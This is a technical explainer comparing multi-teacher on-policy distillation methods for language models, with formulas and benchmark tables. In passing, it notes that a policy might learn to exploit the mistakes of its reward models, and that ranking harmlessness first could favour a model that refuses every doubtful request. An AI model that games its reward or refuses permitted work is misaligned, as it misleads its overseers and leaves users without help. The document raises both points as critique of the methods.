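Distillation trains a new set of weights with the experts as teachers, whereas weight averaging and gates can only recombine changes that the experts have already learned. The resulting model needs no more resources to run than a single expert. Developers of large models use distillation mainly to combine domain experts, such as one for mathematics and one for software engineering, aiming to match every expert in its own domain.

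### Older ways to cover several domains

*MOPD* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares distillation with four alternatives. Joint reinforcement learning includes prompts from every domain in each batch and scores each response with its own domain's reward. It needs no experts, but updates for one domain can undo progress in another. Sequential reinforcement learning trains the model on one domain after another. Each stage can use settings suited to its domain, but later stages may erode what the model learned earlier.

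The remaining alternatives start from finished experts. A developer can have each expert answer prompts from its domain and then fine-tune one student on the answers. The student trains only on text that the experts wrote, but in use it has to continue from its own text, including its mistakes. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) cites a result from imitation learning that a small error rate on the expert's text can lead to a total error that grows, in the worst case, with the square of the response's length.

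Weight merging adds a fraction $c$ of each expert's changes to the shared starting model $\theta_0$:

$$\theta=\theta_0+c\sum_{i=1}^{M}(\theta_i-\theta_0)$$

A plain average sets $c=1/M$, so it keeps only a third of each expert's change when there are three. *Task arithmetic* uses the same formula but lets the developer choose a larger $c$.

### The training loop

Multi-teacher on-policy distillation also starts from finished experts, but the student learns from responses that it writes itself. The full procedure has these steps:

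1. The developer fine-tunes a base model on examples from every domain, which gives a shared checkpoint.
2. For each domain, a copy of this checkpoint goes through reinforcement learning with that domain's reward. The resulting experts stay frozen from here on.
3. The student starts as another copy of the shared checkpoint and writes a response to a prompt.
4. The expert for the prompt's domain reads the response and reports how probable it would have made each token.
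5. An update moves the student's token probabilities towards the expert's, and the loop returns to step 3 with new prompts.

The loss in step 5 is the KL divergence from the student $\pi_\theta$ to the domain's teacher $\pi_d$, averaged over the positions $t$ of the response $y$:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}K_t\right],\qquad K_t=\sum_{s}\pi_\theta(s)\,\big(\log\pi_\theta(s)-\log\pi_d(s)\big)$$

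Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the response, and the expectation averages over prompts and the student's own responses. $K_t$ is the divergence at position $t$, summed over every possible next token $s$, and both probabilities depend on the prompt and the text so far. This *reverse* KL weights by the student's probabilities, so it mainly penalises the student for producing tokens that are unlikely under the teacher. Forward KL weights by the teacher's probabilities and mainly penalises the student for giving too little probability to tokens that are likely under the teacher.

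Differentiating $K_t$ gives two terms. One is the gradient of $\sum_s\pi_\theta(s)$, which is zero because probabilities always sum to 1. The other is an average over the student's next tokens, which training can estimate from the token that the student actually wrote:

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} A_t\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_t)\right],\qquad A_t=\log\pi_d(y_t)-\log\pi_\theta(y_t)$$

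This is the policy-gradient update of ordinary reinforcement learning, with the teacher's log-probability minus the student's as the advantage $A_t$. If the student assigned a token a probability of 40% and the teacher 10%, $A_t$ is $\ln(0.1/0.4)=-1.39$, and the update makes the token less probable. If the student assigned it 20% and the teacher 60%, $A_t$ is $+1.10$, and the update makes it more probable. Ma and colleagues limit the advantage to between −5 and 5 for stability.

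The formula holds the preceding text fixed, so it leaves out each token's effect on later positions. Song and Zheng describe sequence-level versions that include this effect. Even so, the student gets feedback on every token, whereas an ordinary reward is one number for a response of perhaps thousands of tokens. The teacher doesn't have to generate text, and it can process finished responses while the student is still generating others. Ma and colleagues found that this added almost nothing to the running time.

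### Results with experts close to the checkpoint

Ma and colleagues tested all the methods on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 30-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. The domains were competition mathematics, following precise instructions, and software engineering. Their normalised score is retained gain as a fraction, averaged across the three domains.

| Method | Mathematics | Instructions | Software | Normalised score |
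|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.937 |
| Joint reinforcement learning | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.882 |
| Task arithmetic | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.857 |
| Fine-tuning on expert outputs | 0.81 | 1.01 | 0.65 | 0.824 |
| Sequential reinforcement learning | 0.57 | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.775 |
| Plain average of weights | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.328 |

The plain average performs about as well as one would expect from keeping a third of each expert's change. Sequential training covered instructions, then mathematics, then software, and mathematics accuracy fell during the software stage.

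Distillation's lead over joint training is less certain than it appears in the table. About 60% of the lead comes from software engineering, where the distilled model solved eight more of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified than the jointly trained model (50.4% versus 48.8%), with one attempt at each task.

In a second round, Ma and colleagues trained new mathematics and instruction experts from the distilled student, then distilled those experts. This raised the score from 0.937 to 0.986, narrowing the remaining gap.

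They also tried replacing the mathematics expert with Qwen3-235B-A22B, a much larger model that is better at mathematics. At the start of training, the student's KL divergence from this teacher was about 0.19 per token, compared with 0.04 for the original expert. The student's score on the 2026 AIME, a mathematics competition, fell from 54.5% before distillation to 51.6%. With a variant of the loss that compares the teacher's 64 most probable tokens at each position, training collapsed and the score fell below 1%. Distilling from a stronger teacher therefore produced a worse student, at least when the two models' probabilities differed this much.

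### When long responses dominate the loss

Plain distillation did much worse in *Open-MOPD* (Gao, Chi and colleagues, 2026), which trained experts for mathematics, coding and instruction following from SmolLM3-3B, an open three-billion-parameter model. A single student distilled from all three experts retained 35.6% of their gain, less than joint reinforcement learning (49.3%) or task arithmetic (71.7%). Three separate students, each distilled from one expert, retained 88.0%, so the difficulty was in combining the experts rather than in distilling each one.

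Conflicting advice from the experts was an obvious possible cause, so Gao and colleagues had all three experts score the same tokens. On average, the highest and lowest probabilities given to a token differed by more than a factor of 2.7 for only 0.62% of tokens. Removing the tokens the experts disagreed on most from the loss made the results worse.

They identified response length as the cause. Their loss counted every token equally, and the average response had about 10,500 tokens in mathematics and coding but 409 in instruction following. Instruction following supplied 20% of the prompts but only 1% of the tokens, so it had almost no influence on the updates. Ma and colleagues' loss avoids this problem by dividing each response's total by its length.

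Gao and colleagues made three corrections. First, they weighted the tokens so that each domain had a third of the total weight, which meant multiplying the loss on each instruction-following token by about 33. Second, they shifted weight during training towards the domains where the student still differed most from its teacher. Favouring the domains where the difference was already small made training collapse after 74 steps. Third, when they used a batch of responses for several updates, they recalculated the student's part of the advantage after each update, because the student had changed.

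The complete method retained 83.4%, compared with 35.6% for plain distillation. A change in batch settings alone raised plain distillation to 54.0%, so the three corrections account for about 29 of the 48 percentage points gained.

### Experts that have drifted from the checkpoint

Reinforcement learning tends to leave an expert close to its starting model, which makes it easier to distill. In *Branch and Consolidate*, Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026) at the video company Kuaishou studied experts that had moved much further from their starting model. They began with a version of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B that had additional pre-training, and produced six experts by large-scale supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. The experts' domains included general reasoning, image perception and business tasks that require tools.

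They measure how well a teacher suits a student by *token overlap*. At each position in the student's responses, they list the 32 next tokens that each model considers most probable and calculate the share that appears on both lists:

$$o=\frac{|\text{Top}_{32}(\text{student})\cap\text{Top}_{32}(\text{teacher})|}{32}$$

If the lists share 24 tokens, the overlap is 75%. Before distillation, the overlap ranged from 69% for the general-reasoning expert to 86% for the perception expert.

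Low overlap makes the teacher's feedback harder to use. Suppose the teacher assigns high probability to a token that the student almost never samples. The student samples a different token, which receives a negative advantage. Song and Zheng explain that lowering one token's score shifts the others up in proportion to their current probabilities, so the teacher's preferred token gains almost nothing.

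Liang and colleagues also repeated the comparison with public models and data, using five experts trained from a 4-billion-parameter model. The table includes TIES, a merging method that keeps only the largest weight changes and resolves conflicts in their signs, and IM-MOPD, an earlier distillation method that starts from merged weights.

| Method | Retained gain, six company experts | Retained gain, five public experts |
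|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on correct expert outputs | 10.7% | – |
| Plain average of weights | 24.1% | 26.1% |
| Plain distillation | 30.0% | 71.0% |
| TIES, the best merge | 42.3% | – |
| IM-MOPD | 79.8% | 94.1% |
| Full recipe | 97.0% | 97.5% |

Liang and colleagues calculate these percentages differently from Ma and colleagues' scores. They average the benchmark scores over domains before dividing, which gives more weight to domains with large gains. By that formula, Ma and colleagues' distilled model would have retained 94%, so the formula doesn't explain the contrast with 30.0%.

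Token overlap explains only part of it. Three of the five public experts began with 66% to 69% overlap, lower than almost all the company experts, but plain distillation retained 71.0% of their gain. The company experts also had gained only 3.6 benchmark points on average, compared with 27 for the public ones, so a setback in one domain had a large effect on the percentage retained. Plain distillation lowered the student's score on tool-using business tasks by 3.6 points. If that score had stayed the same, the student would have retained 47% of the company experts' gain.

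Liang and colleagues attribute their baseline, plain distillation, to Ma and colleagues, but they average the loss over all tokens, as Gao and colleagues did. Their baseline therefore gives most of the weight to domains with long responses, unlike the loss that Ma and colleagues published.

### The recipe for drifted experts

Liang and colleagues start the student from an equal average of the original checkpoint and all six experts. The average is a poor final model, but it raises token overlap with every expert by 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points, so distillation begins with more usable feedback.

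They then choose prompts that an expert answers correctly and the original student does not. Training on random prompts gave lower loss and higher overlap but a worse student, probably because the student and expert already agreed on most of them. After the first quarter of training, they put prompts the student has failed back into the batches until it answers them correctly.

A frozen copy of the averaged model acts as a seventh teacher. It supervises prompts that the original student could already solve and keeps the student from drifting, much like a KL penalty. The loss covers the teacher's 32 most probable tokens and combines all the others into one remainder. It is averaged over the tokens in each response, then over the responses for each teacher, then over the teachers, so neither long responses nor large datasets receive extra weight.

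With all these parts, the student retained 91.3% of the experts' gain. Changing one part at a time had the following effects:

| Change | Retained gain |
|---|---|
| Average the loss over all tokens | 60.7% |
| Remove the frozen copy | 60.8% |
| Start from the original checkpoint | 71.4% |
| Score only the token the student wrote | 72.6% |
| Choose prompts at random | 77.4% |
| Do not repeat failed prompts | 85.3% |

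The whole gain is only 3.6 benchmark points, so the drop of six percentage points in the last row is about 0.2 points. The order of the larger effects is more trustworthy than the exact values of the small ones. The fourth row differs from the result of Ma and colleagues, who did slightly better when they scored only the token the student wrote (0.937, compared with 0.909 for the 64-token version). When the experts are close to the checkpoint, the student's own tokens seem to give enough information.

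A short refinement stage then improves the domains that lag behind. After the main stage, the student was far from its expert only in general reasoning. Liang and colleagues averaged the student's weights with that expert's, which raised the student's overlap with it from 77% to 86% but lowered the overlap with the domain-reasoning expert to 78%, below their threshold of 80%. They therefore trained the student on both experts again for ten updates, using a frozen copy of the student to supervise the other four domains. General reasoning improved by 2.1 points, domain reasoning and business understanding fell by almost a point each, and the overall retained gain rose from 91.3% to 97.0%.

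The recipe requires experts with the same architecture as the student and a common origin, since averaging their weights would otherwise fail.

### Which experts make good teachers

If distance from the checkpoint makes distillation harder, the experts' training method should matter. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this with Qwen3.5-9B in *TRAIN4MERGE*. In each of three domains, they trained one expert by supervised fine-tuning and another by reinforcement learning, chose versions with similar scores, and distilled each into a fresh copy of the starting model.

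The largest difference appeared on tasks that involve operating a mobile phone. After fine-tuning, the experts succeeded in 22.8% of attempts and their students in 19.9%, so the students retained 44% of their teachers' gains. After reinforcement learning, the experts succeeded in 23.4% and their students in 24.2%, or 115% of the gains. When three experts taught one student, the student's average score was again higher with the experts trained by reinforcement learning (60.0%, compared with 59.0%), although those experts had scored lower on average than the fine-tuned ones.

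Huang and colleagues link the result to how far each expert's weights had moved. For the phone tasks, they added an expert that had gone through fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning:

| Training of the expert | Distance from start | Expert's success rate | Student's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 2.27 | 22.8% | 19.9% |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 1.77 | 23.4% | 21.4% |
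| Reinforcement learning | 0.53 | 23.4% | 24.2% |

The pattern is clear, but it rests on small differences. On a test of 351 attempts, the best student had 15 more successes than the worst, and each expert had about 20 more than the starting model. Huang and colleagues also chose each student's best training checkpoint by its score on the same test. In the other two domains, the students differed by less than one percentage point.

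Initial token overlap was a poor predictor on the phone tasks. The expert trained by reinforcement learning began with slightly less overlap than the fine-tuned one, but its overlap grew about twice as fast in the first 16 updates. A developer may therefore learn more from a short trial run than from measuring overlap before training.

### What the student does not inherit

A student can retain most of the gain in its training domains and still get worse elsewhere. In *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) distilled mathematics experts into Qwen3-8B and tested the students on both easier problems like those in the training data and harder competition problems. The students reached 96% to 103% of their teachers' scores on the easier problems, but scored 2% to 16% below the model they started from on the harder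 ones.

The experts had lost even more ability on the hard problems than their students did. Joint reinforcement learning also did worse than multi-teacher distillation, with an average loss of 15.7 percentage points compared with 11.2. The experts were not the only source of the losses, since students taught by the stronger Qwen3-32B still ended up 3 points below their starting level. Narrow training data is a likely cause, because some of the training sets consisted of school-level exercises, while the starting model could already solve about two thirds of the 2025 AIME problems.

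Broader data did help. When Wang and colleagues kept the 32-billion-parameter teacher and replaced 10% of the school-level problems with a more varied set, the student beat its starting model on all five tests. In another experiment, they added coding prompts with the original model as the teacher. This raised the AIME score from 60.8% to 67.5% and lowered the score on school-level problems by 0.2 points. The frozen copy in Liang and colleagues' recipe works on the same principle.

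Tasks that combine two domains remain difficult. Wang and colleagues distilled a coding teacher and a long-document teacher into one student, which improved at each skill separately. On questions about large code repositories, which require both skills, the student scored 44%, the same as before distillation, while the teachers scored 50% and 58%. In other combinations, the student improved on software-engineering tasks and on one of two tests of mathematics in long documents, but it always scored below the best teacher.

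Sending each prompt to one teacher may contribute to this weakness, since a prompt that combines domains has no single right teacher. *MOPD-Router* (2026) chooses teachers token by token. It uses a teacher only if that teacher would change the student's probabilities in roughly the same direction as training changed the teacher's own. On data with domain labels, this scored 3.95 points higher on average than sending each prompt to the teacher for its domain, but it requires running every teacher on every response. The tests covered mathematics, coding and instruction following separately, so they don't show whether the method helps with tasks that combine them.

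### Whether the budgets include the teachers

The efficiency figures for distillation leave out the training of the experts. Ma and colleagues report that distillation came close to the experts' level after about 25,000 responses in instruction following and 30,000 in software engineering, while joint training needed 150,000 to 180,000 in each domain. But training the three experts took about 500,000 responses, roughly as many as the whole joint run, so distillation used more responses in total.

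Liang and colleagues report that their recipe takes 585 GPU hours, including 35 for refinement, but this figure also excludes training the experts. Their comparison is fair between methods that combine the same experts, but it includes no joint training, so it cannot show whether training experts was worthwhile. Gao and colleagues present their project as feasible on a single eight-GPU machine, which is true of the distillation stage, but their listed settings show 64 GPUs for the initial fine-tuning and for each of the mathematics and coding experts, and 32 for the instruction-following expert.

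### Which developers use the method, and why

Several developers use the method despite this extra work. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training separate experts for domains such as mathematics, coding, agent tasks and instruction following, each with supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. One student then learns from all the experts by on-policy distillation with reverse KL, which is meant to combine their skills in a single model. Gao and colleagues report more than ten teachers.

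NVIDIA uses distillation partly to repair forgetting. According to Gao and colleagues, its Nemotron-Cascade 2 model goes through sequential reinforcement learning, then learns from strong intermediate versions of itself to recover abilities it lost along the way. Liang and colleagues report that Nemotron 3 Ultra also learns from an earlier version of itself in areas that no expert covers. *MOPD-Router* lists GLM-5 and Kimi K3 among the other models trained with the method.

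*KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), also from Kuaishou, describes training experts for software engineering, tool use, terminal use, web coding and general knowledge. The developers chose distillation to reduce the "see-saw effect", in which improving one skill during merging makes another worse.

Xiaomi used the method for MiMo-V2-Flash, a model with 309 billion parameters. Ma and colleagues report that the distilled model beat the relevant expert on five of seven benchmarks and scored lower on the other two, by 2.2 points on an instruction-following test and 0.8 points on SWE-bench Verified. The result shows that distillation works on a large model, but not whether it works better than joint training, because they did not compare other methods at this scale.

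Their reasons are mostly organisational. Separate teams can develop experts at the same time, each with its own algorithm, rewards and settings. Reinforcement learning often takes several attempts to get the settings right, and a failed attempt delays only one expert. In a joint run, restarting to fix one domain means restarting all the others too.

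## Distilling experts whose objectives apply to the same prompt

Suppose a developer wants every mathematics answer to be correct, well reasoned and short, and has trained one expert for each quality. Routing by domain no longer works, because all three experts cover mathematics. The best teacher may instead depend on the response, such as the correctness expert for a wrong answer or the brevity expert for a correct but rambling one.

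Two methods from 2026 distill experts whose objectives apply to the same prompt. SMOPD averages the experts' probabilities at every token, while LMOPD ranks the objectives and picks one expert as the teacher for each response. The main alternative to both is GDPO, which trains a single policy on all the rewards without using experts.

### GDPO: normalising each reward before adding

GDPO modifies group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. In GRPO, the policy writes several responses to each prompt, and each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. With several objectives, developers usually add up the rewards first, but *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows that this discards information. Suppose two responses can each earn 0 or 1 on two rewards. If their totals are 0 and 1,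 their advantages are −0.71 and +0.71. If their totals are 0 and 2, the advantages are the same, although the better response succeeded on both objectives instead of just one.

GDPO normalises each reward separately before adding. The advantage of response $j$ is

$$A_j=\sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_{k,j}-\text{mean}(r_k)}{\text{std}(r_k)}$$

With both weights set to 1, totals of 0 and 1 still give advantages of ±0.71, but totals of 0 and 2 now give ±1.41. A final step rescales the advantages across the whole batch so that they don't grow with the number of rewards.

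Liu, Dong and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems in at most 4,000 tokens. The original model solved 29.8% of problems from the 2024 AIME but exceeded the limit in 91.5% of its responses. Training with GRPO reduced the share of overlong responses to 10.8%, but accuracy fell to 23.1%. Training with GDPO reduced that share to 6.5% and kept accuracy at 29.4%.

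Separate normalisation doesn't remove conflicts, though. The GDPO paper gives an example in which three responses score (1,1,0) on one reward and (0,0,1) on the other. Every total is 1, so GRPO gets no learning signal. At equal weights GDPO gets none either, although the paper states that it would, because the separate advantages, (0.58, 0.58, −1.15) and (−0.58, −0.58, 1.15), cancel exactly. *GD²PO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses such cancellation by dropping responses whose advantages have opposite signs, or that cancel too heavily, and by shrinking the update for prompts that lose many responses. In this example, the stricter rule would drop all three.

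### How a sparse reward disappears

A reward can also fail to influence GDPO because it rarely differs between responses. Wang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *SMOPD*, studied this in models that learn to call software tools. An accuracy reward between −3 and 3 grades the choice of tool and its parameters, and a format reward of 0 or 1 checks for an exact structure of tags. If all the responses in a group have the wrong format, they all score 0, and normalisation can't create a preference between them. If each of $G$ responses has the right format with probability $p$, the chance that a group contains both successes and failures is

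$$1-p^G-(1-p)^G$$

With eight responses and $p=1\%$, only 7.7% of groups give any information about format.

Accuracy can outweigh format even in those groups. In the following example, four responses have accuracy scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3, and only the least accurate one has the right format.

| Accuracy score | Format | Accuracy advantage | Format advantage | Equal weights | Weights 0.1 and 0.9 |
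|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Right | −1.16 | 1.50 | 0.17 | 1.23 |
| 1 | Wrong | −0.39 | −0.50 | −0.44 | −0.49 |
| 2 | Wrong | 0.39 | −0.50 | −0.06 | −0.41 |
| 3 | Wrong | 1.16 | −0.50 | 0.33 | −0.33 |

At equal weights, GDPO reinforces the most accurate response more strongly than the correctly formatted one. Putting 90% of the weight on format reverses this.

The final rescaling step also favours a sparse reward only when that reward dominates. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) derives that, with a single reward, the step multiplies the advantages by $\sqrt{B/M}$ if the reward varies within only $M$ of the batch's $B$ groups. A format reward on its own would therefore get a fourfold boost if it varied in one group in 16. Beside an accuracy reward that varies in every group, it gets little or no boost because accuracy sets the scale for the batch.

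### SMOPD: specialise, then average the teachers

SMOPD first trains two teachers with GDPO from the same starting model. One uses weights of 0.9 on accuracy and 0.1 on format, and the other reverses them. The student then writes its own responses and learns from the average of the teachers' next-token probabilities, together with an ordinary GDPO loss at equal weights:

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_t D_{\text{KL}}\Big(\tfrac12\pi_{\text{acc}}+\tfrac12\pi_{\text{fmt}}\,\Big\|\,\pi_\theta\Big)+\mathcal{L}_{\text{GDPO}}$$

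This is forward KL, whereas the domain methods mostly used reverse KL. Forward KL trains the student to give some probability to every token that either teacher favours. If the format teacher gives an opening tag 95% probability and the accuracy teacher gives it 5%, a student that matches their average writes the tag half the time.

The formatting is unreliable, but correct often enough to make the format reward informative. If half the responses have the right format, 99% of groups of eight contain both successes and failures. The GDPO loss can then reinforce the correct format without help from the teachers.

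The GDPO loss is also useful because distillation alone provides no further training signal once the student matches the teachers' average. On a helpfulness and harmlessness task with a seven-billion-parameter model, Wang and colleagues measured an average reward of 5.498 with GDPO alone, 5.544 with distillation alone, and 5.639 with both losses. In a separate test, switching from forward to reverse KL lowered the full method's score from 5.646 to 5.563.

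### Format compliance at two model sizes

For tool calling, the combined score below is the accuracy reward plus the format reward on 80 test prompts.

| Method | Format, 1.5B | Combined, 1.5B | Format, 3B | Combined, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 5.0% | 1.787 | 97.5% | 2.758 |
| GDPO | 8.8% | 1.849 | 97.5% | 2.728 |
| Accuracy teacher | 1.2% | 1.791 | 95.0% | 2.745 |
| Format teacher | 97.5% | 2.746 | 97.2% | 2.712 |
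| SMOPD | 97.5% | 2.740 | 97.5% | 2.738 |

At 1.5 billion parameters, format compliance rose from 8.8% with GDPO to 97.5% with SMOPD. However, the format teacher also reached 97.5% by itself, with a slightly higher combined score than the student. On this test, distillation added nothing to what a single GDPO run with changed weights achieved.

SMOPD scored 87.1% on API-Bank, a separate tool-use test with 597 items, compared with 83.6% for GDPO and 80.2% for the format teacher. On the Berkeley function-calling benchmark, it scored 70.7%, lower than GDPO's 72.6%.

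At three billion parameters, the baselines already reach 97.5%, so most of the advantage disappears. Plain GRPO has the highest combined score in the table.

GDPO's failure at the smaller size may also be specific to this setup. Liu, Dong and colleagues trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on essentially the same 4,000 examples and measured 80.7% correct formatting for GDPO and 76.3% for GRPO, averaged over five runs. They used the Berkeley benchmark, so these percentages aren't directly comparable with the 8.8% measured here, but a model that had not learned the format would do badly on either test. They also found that the number of steps GDPO needed to learn the format varied considerably between runs, so the 8.8% may come from a run that had not yet learned it.

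### Helpfulness and harmlessness

The tool-calling rewards are compatible, since a correctly formatted call can also be accurate. To test a conflicting pair, Wang and colleagues trained on helpfulness and harmlessness. They used milder teacher weights of 0.7 and 0.3 and averaged the two rewards over three sets of test prompts.

| Method | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
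| GRPO | 5.607 | 5.425 | 5.461 |
| GDPO | 5.598 | 5.498 | 5.583 |
| GD²PO | 5.650 | 5.571 | 5.605 |
| Helpfulness teacher | 5.511 | 5.500 | 5.308 |
| Harmlessness teacher | 5.620 | 5.522 | 5.242 |
| SMOPD | 5.669 | 5.646 | 5.590 |

SMOPD leads on both Qwen models, while GD²PO leads on Llama. The scores have no standard errors, and some of the differences are very small. The test also uses the same reward models as training, so it can't show whether a policy has learned to exploit their mistakes.

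SMOPD's clearest gain is on the seven-billion-parameter model, where it scored 5.115 on helpfulness and 6.176 on harmlessness, compared with 4.990 and 6.006 for GDPO. It nearly matched each teacher on that teacher's own objective (5.153 for helpfulness and 6.179 for harmlessness). As with PAMA's lead over weighted-sum training, a win on both objectives is evidence of better training, not of a trade-off that GDPO couldn't reach. SMOPD used about three times as many training steps in total because it trains two teachers before the student.

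On Llama, both teachers scored below GDPO even on the objective each was supposed to specialise in. Wang and colleagues describe the student as recovering from this, but the teachers seem to have contributed little, because the student's training also includes the GDPO loss and GDPO alone reached 5.583, only 0.007 below SMOPD.

### LMOPD: one teacher for the first unmet objective

Averaging lets a gain on one objective make up for a loss on another. A developer may not want this, since a short wrong answer is no use to someone who needs the right one. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation* (Jang, Campos and Qi, 2026) therefore ranks the objectives. "Lexicographic" refers to dictionary order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same.

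The LMOPD method scores each of the student's responses on every objective and checks the scores in order of priority. A response fails the check for a discrete reward, such as correctness, if it scores below the maximum, and for a continuous reward if it scores below the average for that prompt. The expert for the first failed objective becomes the teacher. If the response passes every check, the student uses its own probabilities as the target, so the response has essentially no effect on training.

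LMOPD judges correctness against a fixed standard, which matters on hard problems. If all eight responses to a problem are wrong, each one's score equals the group average, so GRPO gives no training signal. LMOPD still sends all eight to the correctness expert.

The chosen expert could still push the student in a direction that harms a higher priority. For each possible next token $s$, LMOPD calculates how far expert $m$ would move the student's log-probability,

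$$\Delta_m(s)=\log\pi_m(s)-\log\pi_\theta(s)$$

and subtracts the average change under the student's probabilities. Call the resulting list of corrections $d$ for the chosen expert and $c$ for a higher-priority expert. If their inner product $d\cdot c$ is negative, the corrections conflict, and LMOPD removes the conflicting part:

$$d\;\leftarrow\;d-\frac{d\cdot c}{\lVert c\rVert^2}\,c$$

The invented example below has three tokens that the student considers equally likely.

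| Next token | Conciseness expert | Correctness expert | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Therefore" | +2 | −1 | +0.5 |
| "Check" | −1 | +1 | +0.5 |
| "Alternatively" | −1 | 0 | −1 |

The conciseness expert favours concluding immediately, while the correctness expert favours checking first. After the projection, the student's balance between these two options stays the same, but the student still becomes less likely to start a different approach.

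Jang and colleagues call this a local heuristic. It counts very improbable tokens as much as likely ones and doesn't guarantee that any reward will stay constant. When there are several higher-priority experts, removing one conflict can bring back another.

### Two experts

The tests used an internal Cohere model with about 30 billion parameters and three sets of competition problems, with 50 responses per problem. In the smaller test, the objectives were ordered as correctness, reasoning quality, then conciseness. A single capability expert was the teacher for the first two, and a conciseness expert was the teacher for the third. The table gives retained gains with standard errors.

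| Method | Accuracy | Reasoning quality | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMOPD | 102.9 ± 15.5% | 103.3 ± 5.7% | 46.9 ± 2.2% |
| Weight average, 2:1 for capability | 72.7 ± 14.0% | 84.3 ± 5.3% | 44.4 ± 2.1% |
| Weight average, 1:1 | 61.2 ± 13.7% | 61.6 ± 5.0% | 67.2 ± 2.3% |
| Correctness-gated reinforcement learning | 70.0 ± 13.8% | 40.2 ± 5.0% | 49.1 ± 2.2% |
| GDPO, 25:1:1 for correctness | −31.5 ± 20.1% | −2.4 ± 4.7% | 90.5 ± 3.7% |
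| LMOPD with random routing | 30.4 ± 14.0% | 46.8 ± 4.2% | 72.8 ± 2.0% |
| Capability expert alone | 100% | 100% | 39.2 ± 2.2% |

The percentages magnify small differences, because the capability expert's accuracy was only 3.3 percentage points higher than the starting model's. LMOPD's raw accuracy was 74.5%, compared with 73.5% for the better weight average. Two more LMOPD runs with different random seeds retained 89.4% and 120.2% of the accuracy gain, so all three runs beat the weight average.

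GDPO did much worse at equal weights. Its average response shrank from 16,300 tokens to 6,200, and accuracy fell from 71.1% to 55.9%. But GDPO rewarded conciseness even in wrong answers, while the conciseness expert's reward counted only correct ones. Correctness-gated reinforcement learning, which gives wrong answers no reward, is a fairer baseline.

A simpler alternative is to deploy the capability expert without distillation. It already writes shorter answers than the starting model, and LMOPD raises its raw conciseness score only from 0.796 to 0.798. The gain may be small because the conciseness expert must have taught the student on fewer than 1% of responses. Every response sent to that expert is subject to projection against the capability expert, and only 0.6% of all responses were subject to projection.

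This also makes the random-routing ablation harder to interpret. If random routing split the responses evenly, the conciseness expert did about half of the teaching. The lower accuracy could come from too much conciseness training rather than from matching responses to the wrong teacher. A better control would keep each expert's share the same and shuffle only which responses it teaches.

### Four experts

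The larger test split reasoning quality into correctness of reasoning, verification and efficiency. The reasoning-correctness expert also served as the teacher for answer accuracy.

| Method | Accuracy | Reasoning correctness | Verification | Efficiency | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMOPD | 90.6 ± 15.0% | 88.6 ± 7.0% | −6.8 ± 2.7% | −2.4 ± 2.8% | 28.0 ± 1.1% |
| Without projection | 54.0 ± 13.2% | 69.5 ± 11.1% | −18.4 ± 2.9% | 4.3 ± 3.4% | 39.7 ± 1.0% |
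| Random routing, no projection | −53.7 ± 14.2% | −2.0 ± 13.6% | −39.6 ± 3.6% | 53.8 ± 2.7% | 75.6 ± 1.6% |
| Correctness-gated reinforcement learning | 57.1 ± 9.5% | 55.7 ± 7.7% | 3.2 ± 2.4% | 30.8 ± 4.4% | 25.2 ± 1.8% |
| Weight average, equal | 31.4 ± 14.3% | 51.6 ± 7.5% | −2.3 ± 2.5% | 28.7 ± 2.1% | 40.2 ± 1.4% |
| Reasoning-correctness expert alone | 100% | 100% | 7.7 ± 3.2% | −8.9 ± 3.2% | 13.0 ± 0.9% |

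LMOPD does best among the combined models on the top two priorities, but its verification and efficiency fall slightly below the starting model's, with the drop in efficiency within the margin of error. Projection appears to help accuracy, but each row comes from one training run. Accuracy gains across the repeated two-expert runs had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, so a 37-point difference between single runs is suggestive but not conclusive.

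LMOPD's retained gain on reasoning correctness depends on which expert it is compared with. Jang and colleagues define retained gain relative to the best available specialist, but they use the reasoning-correctness expert, which scored 0.812, rather than the verification expert, which scored 0.826 on the same measure. LMOPD retained about 71% of the verification expert's gain.

The last row shows a problem under the method's own ranking of objectives. The reasoning-correctness expert has higher point estimates than LMOPD, the combined student, on the first three objectives, so it ranks higher under a strict order. Distillation improved only the two lowest-priority objectives, which are supposed to matter only when the higher ones are equal.

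### What a strict order gives up

Under a strict order, no gain in a lower-ranked objective can make up for a loss in a higher-ranked one. If accuracy ranks first, a model with 75.0% accuracy and 16,000-token answers beats one with 74.9% accuracy and 6,000-token answers, though most users would prefer the shorter answers. With policies at (1,3), (2,2) and (3,1), ranking the first objective higher always selects (3,1), one end of the front. If harmlessness ranked first, a model that refused every doubtful request could beat a much more helpful one by being slightly safer.

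Later objectives may also receive almost no training. Suppose 70% of responses are correct and each later check rejects half of the responses that reach it. With five objectives, the last expert would teach on only 4.4% of responses. Jang and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest minimum quotas or softer priorities.

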